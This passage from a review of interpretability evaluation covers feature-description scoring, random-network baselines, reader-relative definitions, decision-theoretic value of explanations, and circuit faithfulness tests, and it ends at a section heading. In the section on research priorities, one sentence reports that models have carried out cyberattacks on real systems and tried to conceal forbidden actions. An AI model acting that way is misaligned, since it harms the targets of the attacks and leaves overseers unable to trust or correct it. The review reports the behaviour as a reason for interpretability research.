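Bills and colleagues applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. According to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, just over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and most descriptions scored poorly. A neuron may get a poor score because it has no short description, because GPT-4 failed to find one, or because the predicting model misapplied a good one. OpenAI reports that people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, so at least some of the poor scores were due to GPT-4's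 descriptions.

High scores for descriptions of neurons were not reliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues tested whether each neuron activated on all texts that referred to the concept in its description, and on no others. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed tests for features from sparse autoencoders that need less compute than earlier ones. These features are inactive on nearly all text, so a description mainly has to predict whether a feature activates at all. In a detection test, a language model reads the description and a whole passage, and decides whether the feature activates anywhere in it. In a fuzzing test, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model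 decides whether they are the ones on which the feature activates. A description that identifies the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so running both helps locate the mistake.

Fuzzing and detection each cost at most about a fifth as much as simulation. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 descriptions on a four-point scale. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, but 81 descriptions are probably too few to show which test agrees best with human judgment. All three tests concern only what activates a feature, not how the feature affects the model's output. One feature had a mediocre detection score of 0.6, yet activating it made the model produce words associated with reputation.

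### Why the comparison texts matter

A detection score depends on which inactive texts the experimenter includes. Suppose a feature activates on texts about delayed or cancelled flights, and we compare the descriptions "air travel" and "flight delays". The judge accepts all 20 activating texts with the first description and 17 with the second, missing three about cancellations. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating texts that the judge accepts and the share of inactive texts that it rejects.

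| Inactive texts | Wrongly accepted for "air travel" | Score | Wrongly accepted for "flight delays" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random texts | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.925 |
| 20 texts on other aspects of air travel | 18 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.875 |

The vague description scores higher than the precise one when the inactive texts are random, but lower when they are similar to the activating texts. If we mix the two kinds of inactive text, the precise description scores higher once similar texts make up about 19% of the total.

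It might seem fairer to use a very large random sample, in which similar texts appear as often as they do in ordinary writing. Suppose that 1,000 texts in a million concern air travel and that the feature activates on 100 of them. At the same error rates, the judge wrongly accepts 810 texts for "air travel" and 90 for "flight delays". The vague description still wins on balanced accuracy, because 810 errors are negligible beside nearly a million correct rejections. A different formula, the F1 score, ignores correct rejections:

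F1 = 2 × correct acceptances / (2 × correct acceptances + wrong acceptances + misses).

This gives 0.20 for "air travel" and 0.62 for "flight delays", so the ranking depends on the formula as well as the texts.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 scoring formulas for this kind of bias. They took the correct labels for which inputs contain a concept, then either removed half of the positive labels, to imitate a description that is too narrow, or added as many wrong ones, to imitate one that is too broad. A good formula should give a lower score in both cases. Only five reliably did, including F1 and ordinary correlation. Balanced accuracy often failed to penalise broad descriptions. So did correlation when half of the test inputs came from the neuron's strongest activations, as in the simulation protocol above. On neurons whose function was already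 known, this biased sampling also made correlation much worse at identifying the correct description.

Some tests have the opposite bias. A language model writes new texts that fit the description, and the experimenter checks whether they activate the feature. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that these tests penalise broad descriptions but can reward ones that are slightly too narrow. For example, "flight delays" would score well for a feature that also responds to cancellations.

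A description can also be accurate without distinguishing a feature from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined expert-written labels for 722 features and found that 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" applied to 101 of them. McCann proposes giving the judge pairs of texts, one that activates only the feature in question and one that activates only a similar feature. A description that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. Requiring a description to distinguish similar features is sensible if the aim is to identify a particular feature. But the 101 features come from two models and 18 layers, and some may respond to the same thing in different places, in which case the shared label would be correct.

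### Current practice

Several studies from 2026 use more demanding comparisons. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests each description on 20 activating passages, 10 on which the feature is completely inactive, and 10 near misses. It still uses balanced accuracy, but the near misses should lower the scores of overly broad descriptions. The study also scores each feature using a description of a different feature, which shows how well a judge can do with a wrong description. It then repeats the test with new passages, and again with the same ones, to separate variation due to the sample from variation due to the judge.

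*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes its harder examples from passages where a similar feature activates and the tested one does not. Two language models from different companies write descriptions, and each tests the other's, so neither benefits from its own habits of phrasing. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), the judge does not know which method produced a feature, and nobody can revise the description once scoring begins. But that study uses only four active and four inactive passages per feature, so one wrong answer can change a feature's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

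Small samples are a serious problem for scores of individual features. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeatedly scored features in two language models while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They calculated how much of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between features:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

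When new activating examples were drawn from the same collection of texts, reliability was about zero for simulation and below 0.2 for detection. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the descriptions mattered much less, with reliability above 0.8 for both tests. Average scores were also fairly stable. In one model, the average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of text.

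Reliability can be low because the scores are noisy or because the features hardly differ. Either way, researchers cannot use such scores to decide which features are the most interpretable. Comparing types of autoencoder is also risky, because the procedural choices together accounted for more variation than the type of autoencoder did. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with new examples and reporting how much the scores change.

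The best available practice is to write descriptions from one set of texts and score them on another, include both random texts and near misses, repeat the test with several samples and judges, and report how a wrong description scores. These steps make a score more informative about whether a description predicts activations, but they do not show that the network learned anything interesting.

### Convincing descriptions of random networks

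In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models of several sizes and on copies with randomized weights. A language model then described and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the larger models, fuzzing scores for the random copies were similar to those for the originals. In a control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, and scores were close to chance, so the judge was not simply approving every description.

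These descriptions of random networks may well be correct. Information about the text can survive random weights, as it did in the random version of BERT, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that detects a particular word. The description "activates on the word *return*" would then accurately predict that feature's activations. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The fuzzing score did not capture this difference.

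*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, the dictionary directions were fixed at random values. In another, they could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). Autoencoders restricted in these ways scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

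The restricted autoencoders could still learn, which makes this result a little less damaging than it first appears. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to some unrelated direction, so it has room to move towards a real feature. The autoencoder with fixed directions cannot do this, but it still learns when to use each direction. The experiment still shows that a score near 0.9 is weak evidence that the learned dictionary is the right one.

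### Testing a score against a stated alternative

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard, proposes a general response to such results, which is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against a specific alternative account of the data.

Under this proposal, researchers first choose a set of questions about the network and how often each should come up. They also choose which explanations to consider and how to measure error. The quality of an explanation *e* is then its average error:

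*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(the network's actual answer to *q*, the answer that *e* implies).

In a detection test, the judge decides whether the feature activates on each passage, and *D* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the flight example, replacing random texts with similar ones changes the questions, so different descriptions can have the lowest error without contradiction. Once researchers fix these choices, which explanation has the lowest error is a fact about the network, though they can only estimate it from a limited sample.

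The null hypothesis might be that random weights would produce equally good scores. To test this, a researcher can repeat the analysis on, for example, 20 randomised copies of the network. If *k* copies score at least as well as the original, the *p*-value is (*k* + 1)/21. This is 0.048 if no copy does as well, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05, and 0.19 if three do. Retraining an autoencoder for each copy would take a lot of computation, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that some other null tests, such as shuffling the labels, take very little.

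The right baseline for a description's score depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the description is informative about a particular feature, it should score higher than another feature's description. Testing whether the feature depends on what the network learned requires a comparison with a network that has random weights. Heap and colleagues' trained models scored well above the noise control but often no higher than copies with random weights, so their scores support the first kind of claim much better than the second.

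Rejecting a null hypothesis does not prove an explanation right, since other explanations may still be possible. Researchers can also choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer. The paper acknowledges this and recommends that they report their choice so that others can object to it. Its proposal exempts exploratory work and studies of what people understand. The proposal can therefore improve the evidence that a description matches a network, but it cannot establish whether anyone understands the description.

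### Whether machine judges avoid human judgement

One reason to replace human judges with a language model is that people interpret the same instructions differently. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of a model that said a monkey would not outlive a human, and cited the average human lifespan. Annotators had to predict how the model would answer when asked whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some thought the explanation implied that the model would compare the two lifespans, while others thought it implied nothing because it did not mention turtles or sharks. The researchers reduced the ambiguity by asking whether the explanation logically entailed an answer. This made the task clearer, but it also meant deciding how a reader should use an explanation.

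Machine judges disagree as well. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated how coherent each feature's strongest activations were, without knowing which autoencoder the feature came from. The correlation between their ratings was 0.74. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B. An interpretability score may therefore depend on which machine judge is used.

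Only comparisons with people can show whether the result applies to them. The automated vision score has the best such evidence, and it depends heavily on human judgement. DreamSim's developers adjusted it to match people's opinions about which images look alike, and Zimmermann and colleagues used human scores to set their formula's constant and check its results.

The agreement might also fail if developers began training networks to score well. Zimmermann and colleagues validated their score on networks that nobody had trained to maximise it, though they see such training as a benefit of automation. A network trained this way could develop units whose images DreamSim rates as similar but a person sees as unrelated, and developers would need new human tests to detect this.

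A language model may also be able to use descriptions that most people would not understand. A list of obscure medical codes could let it predict a feature's activations perfectly. Such a description would be good enough for an automated system that monitors a network, because it is then meant for a language model. If a doctor has to use the description, the experimenter needs to test it on doctors.

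## Definitions relative to a stated reader or decision

An experimenter can specify the reader of an explanation by choosing whom to test. Some researchers want to go further and include the reader in the definition of interpretability, so that "interpretable to this reader" becomes a mathematical statement about a model. Others ask only whether an explanation improves a particular decision.

### Agreement between a model and its reader

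Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability as inference equivariance. The definition involves a model *m*, a reader *h* who also draws conclusions from inputs, and a translation *t* from the model's variables into the reader's terms. The model is interpretable to the reader under that translation if, for every input *x*,

*h*(*t*(*x*)) = *t*(*m*(*x*)).

If we translate the input and let the reader work out the answer, the result must match what we get by running the model and translating its output.

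Their example is a version of the earlier model that classifies digits as even or not even. It takes two numbers, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and outputs a third, *Y*. In the translation, *X*₁ means "is it a one?", *X*₂ means "is it red?" and *Y* means "is it even?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| *X*₁, *X*₂ | Translated input | Reader's answer | Model's output *Y* | Translated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
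| 0, 1 | not a one, red | even | 1 | even |
| 0, 0 | not a one, not red | even | 1 | even |
| 1, 0 | a one, not red | not even | 0 | not even |

In the second row, the reader learns that the digit is neither a one nor red and concludes that it is even. The model turns (0, 0) into 1, which also translates as "even". The routes agree in all three rows if the reader knows that the pictures show only zeros and ones, since otherwise "not a one" could mean a three.

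The table omits red ones. If the model outputs 1 for a red one, the output translates to "even", but the reader's answer is "not even". Barbiero and colleagues would still call the model partially interpretable, because they treat interpretability as a matter of degree. A natural measure is the share of inputs on which the translated output matches the reader's answer, but this depends on how common each input is. In this example, the share would be 75% if all four inputs were equally common, and 99% if red ones made up 1% of the pictures.

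Under this definition, any function is interpretable to some reader, because a network always agrees with an exact copy of itself. A careless translation can make agreement just as easy. If every numerical output translates as "a number", a reader who always answers "a number" agrees with every model that outputs numbers. Barbiero and colleagues exclude such translations by requiring a term and its translation to apply to the same objects. They place no similar limit on the reader, so the definition is informative only when someone specifies a reader we care about.

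Checking the definition on every possible input is impossible for most models. A 10-by-10 image of black or white pixels has 2^100 versions, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Barbiero and colleagues prove that a full check takes fewer steps only when a smaller set of variables preserves everything relevant to the task. If an estimate is good enough, a random sample requires far fewer checks. If the reader and the model agree on all 300 randomly chosen inputs, we can be about 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of inputs drawn the same way. Such a sample reveals little about rare inputs, which may matter most for safety.

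### Four symmetries

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero and several of the same colleagues concede that being able to predict a model's outputs is "essential (but not enough)". They add three conditions and describe all four as symmetries, because each requires something to stay the same under a transformation, such as a translation.

| Symmetry | Requirement | Problem it addresses |
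|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The reader can predict the model's outputs | Informal definitions are hard to test |
| Information invariance | A smaller set of variables keeps everything in the input that is relevant to the output | A full check has too many cases |
| Concept-closure invariance | The model's concepts apply to the same objects as the reader's | Some translations change the meaning |
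| Structural invariance | The model belongs to a class of models that the reader can reason about | A reader may predict outputs without knowing how the model behaves internally |

The paper illustrates structural invariance with a model that gives a high score when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its score is *α*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂) + *β*, which is *β* for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and *α* + *β* for (0, 1) and (1, 0). A student can reason only with linear formulas, which add a fixed amount for each input that is 1. Under any such formula, the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as those for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The model's totals are 2*β* and 2*α* + 2*β*, so no linear formula fits unless *α* is zero. A researcher who can also use formulas with a bend can match the model exactly by starting from *β*, adding *α* for each input that is 1, and subtracting 2*α* when both are.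 The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

Requiring all four symmetries excludes many popular methods. According to the symmetries paper, explanations that assign importance to individual pixels fail information invariance, because they don't reduce the input to a smaller set of relevant variables. A decision tree that splits on individual pixels fails concept-closure invariance, since a pixel is not a concept that people use. Sparse autoencoders fail structural invariance, because they don't restrict how the network computes its output from the features.

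### The Standard Interpretable Model

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, a later paper from much of the same group, converts these ideas into quantities that a computer can calculate. It assumes a reader who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way to judge how strongly each one applies, and limited time for reasoning. From these assumptions it derives three requirements:

- When the reader judges one object to be rounder than another, the model's score for "round" must also be higher. The same applies to every other concept they share.
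- The model's output must not change unless at least one shared concept changes.
- The output must depend on the concepts through a type of formula that the reader can handle, such as a linear one.

The paper now treats inference equivariance, a reader's ability to simulate the model, as part of the requirement for a manageable formula rather than as a separate requirement.

Each requirement has a score that is zero when the model meets it. With one output and one concept, the score for dependence on concepts is

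violation = 1 − cos² *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between the direction in which the output rises fastest and the direction in which the concept does. Suppose that a model represents an object with two numbers and that the concept depends only on the first. If the output rises by 3 for each unit of the first number and by 4 for each unit of the second, the cosine is 3/5 and the violation is 0.64. Most of the output's sensitivity is then to something that the concept doesn't cover. With many concepts, the formula compares the output with all the directions in which the concepts can change.

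Developers can add these scores to the training objective as penalties, or design a model so that it has to meet the requirements. In small experiments, models trained with penalties met the requirements only approximately, and only on inputs like the training data. Building the requirements into the design made them hold for all inputs.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* also reports tests on existing models. In one, the researchers made copies of an image with steadily increasing amounts of red and checked whether three vision-language models ranked them correctly. All three often got the order wrong, and for two of them the answer could depend on which image came first. For Moondream2, which made the most errors, the researchers then matched the model's internal representation of each image to the nearest one from a set of reference images sorted by redness. This recovered the correct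 order without retraining, so Moondream2 had represented redness well enough to rank the images but had failed to use that information when answering.

The researchers also measured how far the language model Qwen2.5 relied on the reasoning it wrote out before an answer. The violation was above 0.8, and they conclude that the information in the reasoning was largely separate from the information that determined the next token. This score covers only small changes around particular inputs, so it does not show what would happen if someone replaced all of the reasoning. The result was better for Steerling-8B, a language model designed to work through labelled concepts. About 500 of its roughly 33,000 concepts were enough to bring the violation below 0.1. But a person could not easily keep track of 500 concepts, and restricting the model to 16 made its predictions worse.

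The paper's most ambitious claim is that a model can be fully interpretable without losing accuracy. The test used small language models trained on children's stories with 623 concepts. A model that used only the concepts had more than ten times the perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of an ordinary model. Adding a residual, a second pathway that can use information outside the concepts, closed most of the gap. In the paper's own design, training the residual cannot affect the part of the model that uses concepts, and anyone can switch the residual off to examine that part alone. With the residual off, however, perplexity returns to roughly the level of the concept-only model.

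Much of the model's predictive ability therefore comes from information that the reader's concepts don't cover. The experiment shows that an interpretable part can work alongside an accurate model, and changing the concepts changed the text as intended. But it doesn't show that the whole model became interpretable in the paper's sense, because the full output can change when no concept does.

### What these definitions assume about the reader

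All these calculations take the reader as given. The symmetries paper states that the properties of the reader's mental models "are assumed to be given". In its own example, a real student who knows only linear formulas could memorise the model's four answers and predict it perfectly. The student in the paper fails because the paper assumes that students don't memorise. For a large network, nobody knows which formulas a given person can follow, and this probably changes with practice.

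*The Standard Interpretable Model* separates the choice of assumptions from their consequences. Once we fix the assumptions, the question of how interpretable a model is becomes mathematical and requires no user study. Different assumptions give different theories, just as changing Euclid's postulates gives different geometries. Claims that depend on people, including claims that a person can predict a model's behavior on new inputs, still require user studies.

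This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves the harder part to others. Mathematicians can study many geometries, but finding out which one describes physical space takes measurements. Similarly, acousticians could write a standard for loudness because they had tested many listeners. The experiments in *The Standard Interpretable Model* used known colour intensities and automatically generated concept labels instead of people's judgements. They show that a model can satisfy a precise description of a reader, but they don't test whether that description fits any real person.

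A reader can also predict a network's outputs accurately without knowing anything about its mechanism. Anyone who can add hours on a clock can predict the outputs of the network that learned modular addition. That network satisfies inference equivariance perfectly, but its readers may not know that it uses Fourier transforms.

The additional symmetries help only if they apply to the intermediate steps. The symmetries paper represents a model by the probabilities it gives to outputs for each input. Two networks that give the same probabilities by different methods therefore count as the same model, unless the description also includes their intermediate variables. Including these variables means the symmetries can distinguish the networks, but someone then has to decide which variables to include.

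The paper also replies to three broader objections. Murphy holds that no universal definition is possible, but the paper argues that a definition can have a universal form and still refer to a particular reader, as three of the symmetries do. A second objection is that symmetries may not capture everything people mean by interpretability, including simplicity. The paper answers that researchers can add or refine them. The third is that the mathematics is unfamiliar, to which the paper responds that precision requires it and that each symmetry has a simple example. The first reply is convincing. The second makes the proposal harder to refute, because its defenders can always say that a missing property requires another symmetry.

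### Judging explanations by what people do with them

If an explanation has a practical purpose, researchers may not need to describe the reader's mind. They can test whether the explanation helps people achieve that purpose. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that this should be a central test of interpretability research. They call work actionable if its findings guide decisions toward a goal outside interpretability, such as making a model more accurate or deciding when to trust it. An action counts only if people would not have taken it without the findings.

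Orgad and colleagues assess actionability on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, ranging from a remark that it "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how well the evidence shows that the action achieves something useful. They rate early work on circuits low on both, but value it as a basis for later research. They rate a study that extracted new chess concepts from a model and taught them to human players high on both.

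Orgad and colleagues also provide a checklist for researchers to choose a problem and an audience, propose an action, carry it out under realistic conditions and compare it with standard alternatives. The comparison matters because simple methods are often hard to beat. On a benchmark they cite, prompting and additional training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable.

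These dimensions help to organise research, but they don't produce a number that two groups could compare. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Jessica Hullman objects that a "concrete task" is still ambiguous. If people do badly on it, the explanation may have failed, the task may have been too hard, or the participants may have been trying to achieve something other than what the researchers measured. Hullman argues that decision theory removes much of this ambiguity by making researchers specify:

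- the possible states of the world
- the actions available
- the score for each action in each state
- the probability of each state before anyone sees any evidence
- the information that the person receives, and how it relates to the states

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use these to calculate the most that any information *V* could be worth:

value of *V* = (best expected score with *V*) − (best expected score without it).

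### A worked example

In Hullman's example, an auditor has to decide whether a language model was trained on toxic comments. The auditor sees a prompt, the model's reply and a list of active features from a sparse autoencoder, and can either flag the model or not. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

Suppose that 30% of models had toxic training data, and that an auditor scores 1 for a correct decision about whether to flag a model and 0 for a wrong one. With no other information, the auditor should never flag a model, which gives an expected score of 0.70. Now suppose the display lists a feature for insults in 80% of the toxic models and 10% of the clean ones. The feature then appears in 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31% of all models, and 0.24/0.31 = 77% of those are toxic. When it is absent, only 0.06/0.69 = 9% are toxic. The best policy is therefore to flag a model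 when the feature appears. This correctly flags the 24% of all models that are toxic and have the feature, and correctly passes the 63% that are clean and lack it. The expected score rises to 0.87, so the display is worth 0.87 − 0.70 = 0.17.

The same display can be worth more or less in a different decision:

| Toxic models | Scoring | Best score without display | Best score with display | Value |
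|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 5% | −10 for a missed toxic model, −1 for a false alarm, 0 if correct | −0.50 | −0.195 | 0.305 |

When only 5% of models are toxic, most models that show the feature are clean. An auditor who wants to be right as often as possible should then call every model clean, so the display has no value to them. It becomes useful again if missing a toxic model is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The display is equally informative about the model in every row, so its usefulness must also depend on how common toxic models are and how bad each kind of error is.

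Hullman finds that many user studies are flawed because researchers tell participants one scoring rule, or none, and then apply another. In the table's 5% case, if researchers asked for accuracy and later penalised missed toxic models heavily, sensible participants would appear to have ignored a useful explanation.

### People still matter

The calculation so far assumes an ideal auditor who knows all the probabilities and always chooses the best action. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation calculated from the input and the model's output cannot help an ideal decision-maker who already has both, because it adds no new information. If such explanations help people, it is because people fail to extract or use all the information they have.

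Researchers have to test people with and without the explanation to measure this help. In the 30% case, suppose that an ideal auditor with all the available information would score 0.90, while real auditors score 0.74 without the explanation and 0.82 with it. The explanation improves their score by 0.08, half of the 0.16 they could have gained. Guo and colleagues call this improvement the behavioural value of the explanation. Defining interpretability relative to a decision avoids having to describe how a reader thinks, but the result still depends on who took part in the test.

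The proof assumes that the input and output determine the explanation, which is true when the explanation comes from one known model. In an audit, however, the model is unknown. A model trained on toxic data and one trained on clean data could give the same reply to a prompt but have different activations. A display of those activations could help even an ideal auditor who had seen only the text. It would be redundant only for an auditor who also had the weights and could work out everything they implied.

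Calculating the ideal score first can prevent wasted experiments. Guo and colleagues applied the method to a simplified decision about whether to perform a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. Using the information perfectly would raise the expected score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without that information, so explanations could potentially improve the decision. They calculated how informative four types of explanation were on their own. Showing a similar past patient was more informative than scoring the importance of each input, but every type contained far less information than the full record.

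This kind of benchmark helps interpret disappointing results. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that adding explanations brought no significant improvement. If a task left people little room to improve, even an excellent explanation would have shown no benefit.

Researchers can ask participants for probabilities as well as decisions. After seeing the feature for insults in the 30% case, an auditor should put the chance of toxic training at 77%. An auditor who says 40% has misread the evidence, while one who says 77% but doesn't flag the model has understood it and made a bad decision. Asking for probabilities brings the method closer to measuring understanding, though only of the fact that matters for the decision.

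Hullman acknowledges that choosing the decision remains subjective. Guo and colleagues reduce the dependence on that choice by calculating values across a class of scoring rules. If one explanation is at least as informative as another under every rule, researchers can rank the two without deciding how bad each mistake is. But many pairs can't be ranked this way, and the class covers only decisions about the same unknown fact.

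### Whether usefulness displaces understanding

Two prominent research teams have moved toward judging their work by its practical effects. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that directly affect the safety of advanced AI. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by taking them apart, but now gives more priority to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

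Lindsey gives two reasons to value internal evidence more. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Models have also carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this behaviour. In both cases the activations may contain information that the text lacks, a situation that Guo and colleagues' proof does not cover.

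Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that practical measures will displace research aimed at understanding. Methods that look inside a network take more work than methods that use only its outputs. If both are judged by the same safety score, research that improves people's understanding of the network without raising the score may lose support. The tools that remain may work for reasons nobody understands.

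The audit shows why the concern is reasonable. Suppose we replace the list of features with a warning light that comes on for 80% of toxic models and 10% of clean ones. The light explains nothing, but its value to an ideal auditor is still 0.17. When the only decision is whether to flag the model, a decision-theoretic score doesn't show whether the auditor had a good explanation or just a warning light.

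Orgad and colleagues do not ask for all research to be immediately useful, and they argue that practical tests can support understanding by showing that a finding is not an artefact of the analysis. Lindsey's plans still include basic research on how models think and generalise. Even so, funders or reviewers may stop supporting work that explains a network without improving a score.

A partial remedy is to test the same explanation on several decisions, including some its designers did not anticipate. An auditor who has flagged a model might next have to choose which training data to remove, or predict whether the model will insult people in another language. An accurate account of what the model had learned might help with both tasks, but the warning light would be little help.

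## Faithfulness, and why many explanations pass the same test

A real account of what a model has learned can be faithful to the network, unlike the auditor's warning light. Faithfulness seems to be the most objective part of interpretability, because researchers can test it without relying on a reader. They can read every number inside a network, repeat any run exactly and change any value partway through. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with other sciences, where instruments limit what scientists can observe. A physicist with comparable access could see and move every atom.

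Researchers have precise tests for explanations of a network, but the scores depend heavily on details of the procedure, and explanations that contradict each other can all get perfect scores. The tests can therefore fail to pick out the correct explanation, even with so much access to the network.

### Matching outputs and matching steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where they also go through the same steps. For example, the claim that the modular addition network adds by carrying digits, as people do, is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

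Under their definition, an explanation is faithful to the extent that the values *s*ᵢ it implies at each layer *i* match the network's activations *x*ᵢ at that layer, over a stated set of inputs.

The argument that this is well-defined starts from networks' success on inputs they never saw in training. To succeed, a network must have learned regularities in its training data and stored them in its internal structure. The calculations that lead from an input to an output therefore contain an explanation of that output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal version of this explanation the ur-explanation. It exists before anyone studies the network, so a researcher's explanation has something definite to match.

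They also hold that each network has only one ur-explanation. They support this with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, the argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. This kind of argument can make it plausible that a successful network has learned something real, but it seems less suited to showing that only one description of what the network learned is correct.

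The definition also doesn't specify how to match an explanation to a model's activations. An explanation might include the statement "the running total is 9", but a layer's activations are a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. To check whether the two match, someone has to decide which activations represent the running total and how, and much of the trouble with faithfulness comes from this decision.

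### Removing everything outside a circuit

The usual test of a circuit avoids the translation by looking only at outputs. Researchers run the network, replace the activations of everything outside the circuit, and see whether the network still does the task. The most studied example is a circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2, an early language model. Its task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right answer is "Mary". The circuit consists mainly of attention heads, the components that move information between words. Wang and colleagues scored it by how far it preserved the model's preference for the right name:

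faithfulness = (circuit's score for "Mary" − its score for "John") / (full model's score for "Mary" − its score for "John").

The result was 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* how much this figure depended on the procedure. They identified six choices that anyone running such a test must make.

| Choice | Some of the options |
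|---|---|
| Size of the parts | whole layers, attention heads, single neurons |
| What to replace | everything a part sends out, or only what it sends to one other part |
| Replacement value | zero, random noise, an average, or the value from another prompt |
| Position | every word in the prompt, or particular words |
| Direction | damage a normal run, or repair a damaged one |
| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it |

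A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same choices about how to measure faithfulness. In retests of Wang and colleagues' circuit, some combinations of choices gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning it favored the wrong name. The combination that best represented Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, replacing individual connections at particular words, had a median score well over 100%.

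The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. If we average the preferences first, the circuit scores 2/2.5 = 80%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average, it scores (50% + 200%)/2 = 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower figure for their circuit too. That average hid large differences between prompts, including a few with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

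Some of these choices change what the test measures as well as the score. Setting an activation to zero removes everything it carried, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with its value from a similar sentence about other people keeps that information. A circuit therefore only has to select the right name to pass the second test, but must also compute that a name is needed to pass the first.

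Miller and colleagues found the same ambiguity in networks with a known algorithm. One tiny network, compiled from a program, computes the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only each character's position, so its values are the same for every text. Replacing them with values from another text changes nothing, but setting them to zero breaks the program. Conmy and colleagues had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, even though their three discovery methods used values from other texts, and the methods appeared to fail. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to suit that kind of replacement and made all three methods work on individual connections. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly. Even for a compiled program, the correct circuit depends on the choice of ablation.

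This is acceptable if researchers state their choice and explain it, but later work has found other ways a reasonable test can mislead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of testing circuits made of connections. One keeps only the connections in the circuit, while the other keeps all outgoing connections from any component that has a connection in the circuit. The second raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points because it includes many connections that the circuit was supposed to work without.

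In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), Yavuz tested a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons were part of how the model recalled capitals. But when Yavuz replaced their values with those from questions about other capitals, the answer hardly changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they supplied a roughly constant signal that the model needed. They showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city, which the comparison with random neurons could not reveal.

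### Swapping internal values

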